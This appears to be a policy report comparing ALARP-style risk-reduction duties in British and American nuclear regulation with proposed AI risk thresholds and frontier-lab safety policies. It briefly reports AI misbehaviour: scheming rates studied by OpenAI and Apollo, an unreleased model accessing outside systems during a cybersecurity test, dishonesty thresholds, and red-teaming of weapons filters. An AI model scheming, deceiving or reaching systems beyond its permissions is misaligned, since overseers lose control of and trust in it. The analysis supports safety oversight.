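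The government accepted all 47 of Fingleton's recommendations in principle, but its response in March 2026 was more cautious on both points. It promised to define "grossly disproportionate" in legislation rather than abolish the test, and to consult on a definition that would maintain the current level of protection. It did not commit to the direction on broadly acceptable risks. Instead, its expert panel would clarify what regulators should expect for such risks, and ministers would take further action if this did not have the effect Fingleton intended. They ruled out changes to the legal dose limits, the framework itself and the assumption that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose.

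After the panel's report in June, ministers wanted a consultation on gross disproportion by the summer, legislation by the end of the year and new regulatory guidance in December. By the end of September, parts of the work were running late, and ONR had published its draft principles without waiting for the panel. ONR's proposed figure of 0.1 mSv is at the lower end of the range that Canadian and Japanese operators use, so it would bring Britain closer to foreign practice but leave the objective at a tenth of the legal limit.

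### The American proposal to keep the limit and drop the duty

The United States may go much further. Its Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) requires nuclear plants, hospitals and other users of radioactive materials to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable" (ALARA), radiation protection's equivalent of ALARP. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider this principle. According to the American Institute of Physics, the order said that ALARA and the scientific model behind it lacked a sound basis and produced irrational results.

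On 1 July 2026 the NRC (2026) announced a proposal to remove ALARA from its regulations while keeping the existing dose limits. The text appeared in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, on 15 July (91 FR 43456), and the comment period closed at the end of August. The rule was still a proposal in early December. The American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT) reported that it could take effect in early 2027. The NRC has begun finalising other changes under the same order. The first major one for reactors lets applicants use test data from government demonstration projects (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, 2026).

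#### What would remain below the limit

The NRC's proposal would replace ALARA with a "graded approach" that still requires precautions below the dose limit, with stricter ones as doses pass set thresholds. For example, AIP reports that workers would need training above 1 mSv a year and monitoring above 5 mSv. As doses came closer to the limit, the NRC's guidance would suggest measures such as shielding or more careful planning of the work.

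These precautions are meant to ensure that nobody exceeds the limit. Under ALARA, employers must also consider whether a dose safely below the limit could reasonably be lower. Suppose a worker receives 20 mSv a year, well under the American limit of 50, and a cheap shield would halve the dose. Under ALARA, the employer should fit the shield. Under the graded approach, the employer would have to fit it only if 20 mSv had passed a threshold at which a shield was required. The employer could choose to do more, but would have no general duty to look for improvements.

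This matters more in the United States than in Britain, because the American limit for workers is two and a half times the British one. Assuming a 5% risk of death per sievert, each year of exposure at the American limit of 50 mSv carries about a 1 in 400 chance of death, which HSE would regard as intolerable. In 1991 the NRC declined to adopt the lower limit that international experts recommended, so it has relied on ALARA to keep doses well below a rather permissive limit.

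The proposal would also let some workers exceed the annual limit if their doses stayed within a cap covering several years. Companies could apply for higher limits for members of the public, case by case.

#### The case for dropping ALARA

The NRC's argument closely resembles Fingleton's. The agency thinks companies have come to believe they must use any available means of reducing a dose, however small the benefit. It also thinks inspectors may enforce such a vague requirement inconsistently. Companies differ widely in how much they will pay to avoid radiation exposure, and they generally pay far more than the NRC's valuation. AIP gives that valuation as $5,200 per person-rem, where one person-rem is a dose of 10 mSv to one person. On the same assumption about cancer, this is about $10 million for each death prevented.

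The NRC considered clarifying what ALARA means, but decided this would not solve the problem for good. Its chairman, Ho Nieh, said the agency was "just removing the ambiguity", as McDermott (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*. He expected few changes at existing large reactors, but thought companies designing smaller ones could work faster if they knew exactly what the rules required.

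The savings estimated in the NRC's draft analysis do not suggest that ALARA is a large burden on the plants already operating. They total about $9.5 million a year for all the companies and institutions the NRC regulates. Even if the country's 90 or so power reactors received the whole amount, each would save only about $100,000 a year. The analysis also mentions benefits that the NRC could not quantify, and faster design of new reactors might be worth much more.

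#### The case for keeping it

Some of the best arguments against the proposal come from the NRC itself. In 2021 it rejected petitions to abolish ALARA, explaining that a company complies if it has taken reasonable measures to track and reduce doses, even if it has not reduced them to the absolute minimum. The NRC says this is still true, but it changed its view of how well the principle works in practice after a presidential order.

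The science has not removed the reason for the duty either. The NRC accepts that no alternative to the linear model is ready for use. It also cites research suggesting that if there is a dose below which radiation causes no cancer, that dose is no higher than 10 mSv, a fifth of the annual limit for workers. According to McDermott, the agency has said that its limits are well below the levels associated with health effects. For the worker limit, that claim is hard to reconcile with the NRC's own text.

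The NRC decided against relying on limits alone. Under that approach, which it calls "go/no-go", inspectors would mainly check that doses were below the limit, and other precautions would matter less. The NRC concluded that the evidence did not support this, because nobody has established a safe threshold for cancer. It therefore holds that some precautions are needed even below the limit, but that regulators should specify them in advance.

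The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former US Environmental Protection Agency staff, argues in *EPN Comments on NRC Radiation Framework* (2026) that greater exposure of workers and the public is a cost of the rule, and that the NRC has treated it as a benefit without calculating it. The objection is fair, because if companies save money by no longer having to reduce some doses, those doses will presumably be higher, and the savings should be set against the extra harm.

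Specialists in radiation protection see some merit on both sides. Nuclear News' *A closer look at NRC's proposed rule eliminating ALARA* (2026) reports that health physicists consider ALARA basically sound but consistently misinterpreted. That supports reform, though not obviously abolition. Fixed thresholds would make clear when companies had done enough, which ALARA has failed to do. They would also give companies new numbers to aim for, much as ONR's objectives did, and the limit those numbers support is itself high.

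#### Would doses rise?

McDermott asks whether doses could creep closer to the limits without ALARA. The NRC expects its remaining standards and normal industry practice to prevent this. The NRC may be right about existing plants, which have the shielding, equipment and trained staff they acquired under ALARA. The proposal would let them keep their programmes unchanged.

The US Energy Department has already stopped using ALARA, so doses at its sites may provide the first evidence. A clear rise, with no change in the kind of work, would suggest that the duty had been keeping doses down. If doses stayed low for a few years, that might only be because the old equipment and habits were still in place. New reactors would be a better test, because their designers would choose the layout and shielding without a general duty to reduce doses further. It could take a decade or more to build enough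 of them and measure their workers' doses.

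## How have researchers proposed to adapt the framework to AI?

The idea of using the British arrangement for AI goes back to Koessler and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, who described in 2024 how a developer could use two risk thresholds. Above the upper threshold, a model's risk would be unacceptable under any circumstances. Below the lower one, the developer could go ahead without further safety measures. Between the two, it could go ahead only once the risk was as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

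They described this as a practice in other industries and did not recommend it for AI. They also pointed out that the middle band could instead require a developer, for example, to gather more information about the risk or to notify its board or a regulator. These requirements are much weaker than ALARP, because a developer can notify its board without making the model any safer. Two thresholds answer the ceiling-as-floor critique only if the band between them contains a duty to reduce risk.

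The two-threshold version for AI also differs from British law in how it treats low risks. Under British law, the duty to reduce a risk continues even when the risk is broadly acceptable, though HSE and ONR seldom press for improvements at that point. In the AI version, the duty would end at the lower threshold, which would give developers a second point at which they could stop reducing risk.

### Two ways to use a risk threshold

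A developer can use a risk threshold directly by estimating the risk before a major decision, such as whether to release a model, and comparing the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate exceeds the threshold, the developer adds safeguards and estimates the risk again.

A developer can also use the threshold indirectly, to decide which capabilities should trigger safeguards. It first decides how much risk is acceptable. It then builds a risk model, which traces the steps from a capability to the harm it could cause. Finally, it works out how capable an AI system would have to be for the risk to exceed the threshold without safeguards. Suppose a developer will accept an added 1 in 1,000 chance per year of a major attack on a power grid. Using its risk model, it might estimate that the risk would exceed this level if an AI system could find flaws in industrial control software without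 expert help. The developer would then test its AI systems for that ability.

Koessler and colleagues recommended relying mainly on capability thresholds, because developers can test capabilities much more reliably than they can estimate risks. They thought risk thresholds should inform decisions but not settle them. If risk estimates suggested that a capability threshold was too lenient, a developer might still leave it unchanged because the capability was very beneficial or the estimates were poor. A nuclear operator would have to justify a similar decision to ONR, but an AI developer might not have to convince anyone outside the company.

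The indirect method also tends to drop the duty to keep reducing risk. ALARP requires a developer to keep comparing the remaining risk with the cost of reducing it. A capability threshold only specifies when safeguards are needed, and perhaps which ones, so a developer that has put them in place has met the requirement. Koessler and colleagues therefore prefer a method that mostly produces more lines, and they have less trust in the method that includes the ALARP band.

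Setting a separate limit for each danger can also make the total risk harder to see. American regulators used to set separate limits for three dangers of a rocket launch (flying debris, toxic gas and blast), each at 30 in a million. They replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. An AI developer that only just met equal limits for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control would be running about three times the risk that any one limit allows.

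### Who sets the limit, and who answers for it?

Koessler and colleagues considered regulators the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, a report by Behrens and Özcan for the think tank Centre for Future Generations, supports this view by comparing nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They found that in all four industries, governments commonly decide how much risk is acceptable, companies must show that their products are safe enough, and inspectors check at the start and again later. At the time of the report, AI companies mostly governed themselves under voluntary commitments.

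Their account of ALARP is less reliable. They expand the last letter as "Possible" and describe the principle as reducing risk to the lowest level that is economically and technically feasible. But an operator in Britain may refuse a feasible measure if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk, as they later acknowledge. They also present ALARP as a qualitative approach in which numerical thresholds matter less. This makes it sound like an alternative to a limit, but British regulators use the two together.

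In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe in more detail what a developer would do. They begin with a risk tolerance, the total risk from AI that society is willing to accept, which they think regulators should set through a democratic process. Until that happens, they want developers to state their own tolerance, consult the public and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries.

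One of their examples, used to illustrate the format, is a 10% yearly chance that a language model enables somebody to damage critical infrastructure. A limit alone may not be enough, because if the risk stayed at 10% every year, the chance of at least one such attack within ten years would be about 65%.

The developer then converts the tolerance into pairs of measurements. Each pair has a "key risk indicator", such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, which represents the danger, and a "key control indicator", which represents the strength of the safeguards. As a hypothetical example, a model that completes half the hacking tasks might need safeguards that block 99% of attempts to misuse it. If the developer cannot reach the required level of safeguards, it must pause development.

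This rule is firm, but it only sets a minimum. A developer whose safeguards blocked 99% of attempts would comply, even if a cheap improvement could raise the figure to 99.9% and let through only a tenth as many. Campos and colleagues say their framework aims to keep risk below unacceptable levels at all times, which a developer can do without considering what more it could reasonably do to reduce risk.

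They also want each developer to appoint risk owners, who are each personally responsible for managing a particular risk. The board would oversee senior managers' decisions about risk, and an independent audit team could challenge those decisions. As with the British dutyholder, everyone knows who is responsible. But the dutyholder is a company that answers to a regulator and the courts, whereas a risk owner answers to other people in the same company.

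### A numerical limit on help with weapons

In February 2025, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which proposes limits for eight kinds of risk. The most detailed limit concerns chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Under it, a model would pose an intolerable risk if it raised an attacker's chance of success by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage of an attack.

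A developer would measure this with an uplift study. One group of participants plans a fictitious attack using only the internet, while another group also uses the model. Experts then score both sets of plans.

A model that raised a novice's chance of success from 5% to 30% would reach the limit, but one that raised it from 1% to 20% would not, even though it made success 20 times as likely. A developer could therefore stay within the limit and still have a very dangerous model.

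The paper builds in a margin of safety. It distinguishes detectable, substantial and severe increases in danger, and sets the limit at roughly the substantial level. A model that raised a novice to the standard of a human expert would cause a severe increase, so under another of the paper's measures, raising the novice halfway is already intolerable. The paper also recommends setting some limits without taking any account of safeguards, because when it was written users could bypass or remove virtually all of them. Such a limit is close to a red line in the strict sense.

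Even below the limit, the paper recommends that developers treat a small but detectable increase as a reason to look harder for other dangers, and that they invest adequately in safeguards before the increase becomes substantial. This is closer to a duty than anything in the rules that Campos and colleagues propose for thresholds. But the paper doesn't say how a developer or regulator would decide whether an investment was adequate, whereas ALARP provides the test of gross disproportion.

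Even a strict limit could fail if the baseline is poorly chosen. If a developer compared each model only with its predecessor, three releases could each add 10 percentage points, for a total of 30, without any one of them reaching 25. The paper warns that comparisons with existing models can become a slippery slope and says developers should not rely on them alone.

Under the paper's proposal, governments would set the limits, and developers would have to prove in a safety case that their models were within them. Regulators and government AI safety institutes would need enough expertise to check those claims.

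### Bringing in ALARP from safety engineering

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) start from safety engineering rather than AI thresholds, and argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case without much of the practice behind it. Many proposed safety cases for AI focus on showing that a finished model did nothing dangerous in tests. They compare this with aviation, where safety depends on the decisions engineers make throughout an aircraft's development, not only on its test results. They want developers to begin the safety case before training and maintain it until they retire the model.

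The developer would first try to eliminate each hazard. If that was impossible, it would make the harm less likely or less severe, and then document the remaining risk. In the proposal's example, the hazard is a model's knowledge of weapons. The developer cannot remove every relevant document from its enormous training dataset. It can train the model on human feedback, but that is imperfect, so it might also train the model to reason about safety rules before answering. The risk owner would then decide whether to accept the remaining risk or spend more on reducing it.

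ALARP applies to that last decision. Feakins and colleagues cite work in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems, reduced the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A scheming model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. A developer with a limit of 1% could stop there, but ALARP would require it to ask whether it could reasonably get the rate down to 0.1%.

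#### Harms of extreme severity

Feakins and colleagues note that risk is hard to assess if a model has even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, because the severity then appears infinite. They think ALARP eases the problem, since a risk owner may decide to deploy a system once the effort of reducing the risk further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

However, this works only if the severity is finite. If the harm were infinite, any measure that made it slightly less likely would be worth an infinite amount, so no cost could be disproportionate and the developer would never finish reducing the risk.

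Putting a finite value on human extinction limits how much the developer must spend to reduce the risk. At the illustrative £2 million a life, the deaths of 8 billion people would amount to £16 quadrillion. A measure that cut the yearly chance of extinction by one in a billion would then be worth £16 million, and with a disproportion factor of 10 the developer would have to spend up to £160 million on it. This calculation leaves out future generations and depends on a probability that is very hard to estimate.

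A risk can remain intolerable even after a developer has taken every reasonable measure to reduce it. If the chance of catastrophe were still 1 in 100, the developer could proceed under ALARP alone, and only an upper limit on risk would prevent that. Extending HSE's formula for accidents at chemical sites to 8 billion deaths, far beyond its intended use, would give a limit of about 1 in 800 billion a year.

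Feakins and colleagues say regulators, users and developers need to decide how much remaining risk they will tolerate, but don't propose a figure. They also leave the standards and regulations that support safety cases in other industries largely to future research. This is a serious gap, because without outside enforcement the company that profits from a release also decides when it has spent enough on safety. They acknowledge the danger, citing the Nimrod inquiry's warning about safety cases that exist only on paper.

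### What experts think of red lines and ALARP

In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) asked a wider group about several of these ideas. They invited 379 experts, mostly from a network run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree) and could skip any of them.

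The survey defined red lines as capabilities that are unacceptable regardless of safeguards. The table gives the average scores for the statements most relevant to combining a limit on risk with a duty to reduce it.

| Statement, in brief | Average score |
|---|---|
| Some thresholds should be red lines | 1.01 |
| If a model crosses a red line, the company should pause development and deployment | 1.27 |
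| There should be a level above which risk is unacceptable | 1.25 |
| There should be a level below which risk is broadly acceptable | 0.91 |
| Between those levels, companies should keep risk ALARP | 0.90 |
| Risk thresholds should come in two tiers, one at each of these levels | 0.02 |
| Companies may downplay risks to stay below thresholds | 1.44 |

Participants thus supported both red lines and an ALARP band. They knew roughly what ALARP would require, because the statement on it explained that companies would have to add safeguards "unless their costs are grossly disproportionate to their benefits".

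The respondents were neutral on having two tiers, which looks inconsistent because they had agreed with each level separately. Some wanted more than two, and about a third had no opinion or said they didn't know.

Survey participants were also split on whether a risk threshold should automatically block a release (average score 0), mainly because methods of estimating risk are unreliable. They were much surer about enforcement. The statement they agreed with most in the survey was that outsiders should be able to verify whether a system exceeds a threshold (1.56). They also wanted governments to be able to enforce thresholds (1.46), and strongly rejected letting AI companies set thresholds on their own (−1.43).

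The survey is only moderate evidence of support for ALARP. At most 120 people answered the group of statements that included it. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that they never asked directly whether thresholds were appropriate, which may have implied that thresholds were. Schuett had also co-written the 2024 paper that described the ALARP band for AI, so participants were reacting to an idea he had already helped develop.

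No statement in the survey covered what a company should do when its model is just short of a red line, which is the most important omission for the ceiling-as-floor critique. The survey applied ALARP to levels of risk and treated red lines as a separate kind of threshold with a single tier. Participants endorsed both a prohibition and a duty to reduce risk, but they were not asked whether the duty should apply below the red line.

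### How the proposals compare

| Source | Upper limit | Duty below it | Who must prove safety | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koessler and colleagues | Yes, preferably set by regulators | ALARP, as one option | The developer, if regulators require it | The developer for now, possibly a regulator later |
| Behrens and Özcan | Yes, set by governments | Described for British nuclear power | The developer | Government and independent inspectors |
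| Campos and colleagues | Yes, preferably set by regulators | None beyond the required minimum | The developer, mainly to its own board and auditors | The board and auditors |
| *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* | Yes, with figures | Adequate investment in safeguards, with no test | The developer | Regulators |
| Feakins and colleagues | Left for others to agree | ALARP | The developer | Left largely to future research |
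| Experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues | Yes | ALARP | The developer, with a safety case if a model exceeds a capability threshold | Governments, with checks by accredited outsiders |

Campos and colleagues only add more lines, although theirs are more precise than most and they name the people responsible. The method that Koessler and colleagues recommend also largely just adds lines. The Berkeley limits are mainly lines too, with a loose expectation of further risk reduction below them. Behrens and Özcan add an enforcer, but they don't list a duty to keep reducing risk among the features the four industries share.

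Feakins and colleagues have nearly the opposite problem, because they include the duty to reduce risk but no limit or enforcer. None of the five proposals firmly combines all four elements. The survey participants came closest, but they chose from a list and did not have to make the parts fit together.

### A red line with a duty beneath it

AI help with biological weapons can illustrate how the parts of the framework might fit together. In 2024 a group of Western and Chinese scientists proposed a red line that no AI system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. In the example below, the upper figure comes from the Berkeley paper and the lower one is invented.

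| Level | Increase in a novice's chance of success | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 25 percentage points or more, ignoring safeguards | Not release the model, whatever its benefits |
| Duty to reduce | From 2 to 25 percentage points | Prove to a regulator before release that the remaining risk is ALARP |
| Lighter scrutiny | Less than 2 percentage points | Follow good practice and adopt obvious, cheap safeguards |

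All three levels describe what the model could do without safeguards, so the developer could not escape the prohibition by promising to add a filter. Below the line, safeguards count, because the duty is to reduce the risk that remains when people use the model.

Suppose a model raises a novice's chance of success from 2% to 12%. If only the prohibition applied, the developer could release the model with no safeguards, since the increase of 10 percentage points is well below the limit of 25. The duty to reduce risk would require the developer to consider removing dangerous research from the training data, training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers and checking the identity of customers who want help with advanced biology.

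Suppose also that a filter would reduce the increase from 10 percentage points to 4. If somebody attempts an attack once every five years, and a successful attack causes $10 billion of damage:

attacks prevented per year = 0.2 attempts × 0.06 = 0.012

value of the filter = 0.012 × $10 billion = $120 million a year

If the filter cost $3 million a year, the developer would clearly have to install it. The cost should include any harm to legitimate work, such as vaccine research the filter blocked by mistake. If attempts were 100 times rarer, the filter would be worth $1.2 million a year, and the developer would have to install it only if the regulator applied a disproportion factor of at least 2.5.

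The lower level could tempt developers to run small studies that fail to detect a real effect. The Berkeley paper suggests judging a model by the upper end of the confidence interval, the range in which the true effect plausibly lies. If a study found an increase of 1 percentage point but the interval extended to 8, the model would remain in the middle band, and the developer would have a reason to pay for a larger study.

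The duty to reduce risk would still apply at the lowest level of risk, as in British law, although the regulator would spend little time on risks at that level. The regulator would also have to use a fixed baseline, such as what a novice could do with the internet and textbooks but no AI, so that a series of small increases could not add up unnoticed.

At first, the regulator would have little good practice to rely on, since the survey participants agreed that nobody yet knows which safeguards are adequate for which capabilities (1.13). A model that anyone can download would be the hardest case, because the developer cannot monitor how people use it, add a filter later or withdraw it. Before releasing such a model, the developer would have to show that keeping it on its own servers was not reasonably practicable.

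## Do existing AI rules and company policies require risk reduction below their limits?

Existing AI rules and company policies mostly do not require risk reduction below their limits. They generally set thresholds, attach safeguards to them and require little more once the safeguards are in place. The clearest exception is Article 9 of the EU's AI Act, which requires developers of high-risk systems to reduce risks as far as technically feasible. Anthropic has promised something similar in one narrow situation.

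The British framework has four parts to look for in each document: a limit on risk, a duty to keep reducing risk below that limit, a requirement that the company prove it has met the duty, and an outside authority that can enforce the duty.

### The Seoul commitments

The law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* reports that a group of AI companies agreed at the May 2024 summit to define intolerable risk and publish their thresholds for it. They also agreed not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards could not keep its risks below those thresholds.

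This is formally a strict limit, because a company that cannot meet it must stop. But each company chose its own threshold, and the promise does not require it to reduce risks below that threshold. Suppose a company decided that a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe was intolerable, and its safeguards brought the risk down to 1 in 1,100. It would have kept its promise even if another week's work could have halved the risk.

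At the same summit, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Shared thresholds would have stopped companies from choosing lenient ones, but would not have required them to reduce risk below the threshold. The company commitments were voluntary, so no regulator could punish a company for breaking them.

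### The White House Accord

The most prominent American commitment is newer and has even less of a limit. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), each company should have internal controls on its models, an internal team to check the controls, an external auditor to assess whether they work, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone involved.

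The Accord doesn't define an intolerable level of risk, but it includes something like a behavioural red line, which is that companies should ensure their models don't hack into systems in unintended ways. Companies should also fix the problems that their checks reveal. How much this reduces risk depends on what an auditor counts as a problem. If a filter works as the company intended, the auditor may have nothing to report, even if a much better filter is available at the same price.

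*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed in December for these steps. By 31 December each company must form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to have a board committee meet to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

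If each company writes its own minimum standards, its auditor might check only whether the company meets them. The Accord also creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves.

A promise to meet regularly and agree on best practices is the part most likely to later support a duty to reduce risk. It could give AI regulators some of the good practice they lack.

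### Anthropic's limit now depends on its competitors

Anthropic used to have a firmer limit. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless the company's safeguards would keep risks "below acceptable levels". *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI, explains that the original policy committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

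Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, separates what the company will do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make chemical or biological weapons, it recommends that the developer make a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard but does not guarantee it, and it will not commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own.

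Its reason is that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If a careful developer stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do useful safety research. This argument has some merit, but it makes the limit conditional. One commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* called the change from an unconditional to a conditional policy "massive".

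The policy still requires Anthropic to delay a highly capable model in two situations. If Anthropic has a clear lead, it must delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument about their own models, Anthropic must delay until it matches or exceeds their overall risk reduction. The policy doesn't require a delay in the more likely case where several companies are close together and some of them are careless, although Anthropic says it would strongly consider one.

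Anthropic may also justify going ahead partly by arguing that other companies' models already pose much of the risk. It must then publish an analysis of its competitors and get the decision approved by its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of independent trustees. A British nuclear operator could not justify an intolerable risk by showing that other plants were worse.

### The company wording closest to ALARP

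An appendix to Anthropic's policy commits the company to "general upleveling". If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic "could implement at comparable (or lower) effort or cost", the company will "make a significant effort to meet or exceed that performance standard".

This resembles the British use of good practice in that a better measure at one company raises what another must attempt. Because it also applies whether or not Anthropic has crossed a threshold, it is a duty to keep reducing risk, though a much weaker one than ALARP.

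The commitment's main weakness is that it compares Anthropic's cost with its competitor's, whereas ALARP compares the cost with the risk removed. Suppose a competitor spends $5 million on a filter that blocks more requests for help with biological weapons. If Anthropic could install an equally good filter for $5 million, it would have to make a significant effort to do so. Now suppose the filter would cost Anthropic $15 million because its systems are different, and would prevent $100 million of expected harm. The commitment would probably not apply, but ALARP would require a British operator to install the filter.

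The commitment also requires nothing of Anthropic until a competitor has acted. If every company settled for the same modest safeguards, much as knitting companies all settled for 90 decibels, the commitment would not require Anthropic to improve. Anthropic adds that it will "not necessarily delay AI development and deployment" while it catches up.

#### Other pressure to improve

Anthropic has promised to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons or replace them with measures at least as robust. This is similar to HSE's rule against removing a working safety measure to save money. The company also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap with goals for raising its standards over time, which it describes as "not hard commitments".

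The Roadmap has led to at least one improvement. In February 2026 Anthropic aimed to find ways around its weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders who find such weaknesses. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, an automated system achieved this in October, almost three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, but the example shows that a company can keep working on a safeguard without having crossed a new threshold.

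Anthropic has also done extra analysis below a threshold. In February 2026 it concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automating AI research, but said that a crossing was becoming harder to rule out with confidence. It published a report on the risk of sabotage anyway, because it had promised one for every model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. This is a sensible response to uncertainty, though a report does not itself reduce the risk.

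#### Who decides whether Anthropic has done enough

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report that must explain whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. A model can pass this test even if the company could reasonably reduce the risks further. Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits a year and causes $1 billion of expected harm, and a $10 million safeguard would halve that harm. ALARP would require the company to add the safeguard, but a comparison of total risks and benefits would not, because the benefits already far exceed the risks.

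Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, presents its argument about misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, as eight numbered claims, much like a safety case. Most of the claims are that some form of harm is low, unlikely or likely to be mitigated. The eight do not include a claim that Anthropic has taken every reasonable measure to reduce the risk.

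Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether the report is adequate and whether to go ahead. They normally tell the board and the Trust afterwards. Outside reviewers must examine a report if it covers a highly capable model and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. A model counts as highly capable if it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Anthropic said in November 2026 that it had met this threshold, based on expected progress.

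The reviewers must publish recommendations "for further reducing identified risks". This is the closest Anthropic's policy comes to having an inspector ask what more the company could do, but Anthropic may reject the recommendations, whereas an ONR inspector can refuse permission. A separate annual review by outsiders checks only whether Anthropic followed its own procedures.

Anthropic can also be more cautious than its policy requires. On 30 November 2026 it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The pause may reduce risk more than any clause in the policy, but Anthropic can also end it.

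### OpenAI's "sufficiently minimized" risks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, has two levels of dangerous capability. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the High level until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. At the Critical level, this condition also applies during development.

The word "sufficiently" allows OpenAI to stop before it has tried every reasonable measure to reduce a risk, and OpenAI decides when to stop. "Minimized" on its own would sound like ALARP, which requires all such measures. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees their decisions. The condition doesn't apply to models below the High level.

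In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said this framework was still the foundation of how it manages the most serious risks. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules by August. An unreleased model had accessed outside systems during a cybersecurity test, and OpenAI paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training based on rewards) while it strengthened its safeguards.

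In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, OpenAI introduced safety cases and reviews at each stage. A model needs a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and another before release. ONR similarly gives permission for a reactor in stages, but OpenAI gives itself permission.

A safety case does not necessarily include a duty to reduce risk. If OpenAI's staff only have to show that a risk is low enough, they can leave the safeguards they considered and rejected out of the safety case. In an ALARP safety case, those safeguards and the reasons for rejecting them would be central to the argument.

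### Tiers at Google DeepMind and in Shanghai

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also bases its requirements on a model's capabilities. Once a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company must plan safeguards or suspend deployment until it has dealt with the risk. One level covers models that speed up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate, and another covers models that can fully automate the work of an AI research team. Each level can bring stricter safeguards, but a model below a level does not face that level's requirements.

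Two older policies in the same comparison show how easily a tier can make everything below it look acceptable. Meta's July 2025 policy sorted models by whether they could help someone carry out a catastrophic attack, and it put models that gave no significant help in a category called "release".

xAI's policy of August 2025 set numbers. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and to be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. A model that was dishonest in 49% of cases would have passed. The Future of Life Institute also found that xAI had not linked these thresholds to particular safeguards, so a developer could not tell from the policy what to do as a model approached one.

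The *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a Chinese research institute, and the consultancy Concordia AI, looks more like the British triangle. It has red lines, which mark intolerable risk, and yellow lines, which act as early warnings. Below the yellow line, developers may deploy a model routinely while monitoring it. Between the lines, they must strengthen safeguards and control deployment. Above the red line, they must suspend development or deployment.

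The yellow zone improves on a single red line because developers must act well before the risk becomes intolerable. But they only have to strengthen their safeguards, not continue until further effort would be grossly disproportionate. Two developers in the yellow zone could add very different amounts of protection and both say they had complied. The framework is also voluntary, so no regulator would decide which of them had done enough.

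### Two European approaches to acceptable risk

European law treats powerful general-purpose models differently from systems for particular high-risk uses. Developers of the most powerful models can show that they comply with the AI Act by following the EU's Code of Practice. As the Future of Life Institute summarises it, Measure 4.1 of the Code requires signatories to set measurable thresholds for acceptable risk and explain how these guide their decisions. They must also justify why this approach ensures safety, and add a safety margin in case their estimates are wrong or their safeguards fail.

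The Code's margin requires a developer to keep risk some way below its threshold, but only down to a fixed point. If the threshold were a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of catastrophe and the margin were a factor of five, the developer would have to reduce the risk to 1 in 5,000. It could then stop, unless it had promised more elsewhere. The Code therefore sets a stricter limit but no clear duty to reduce risk below it.

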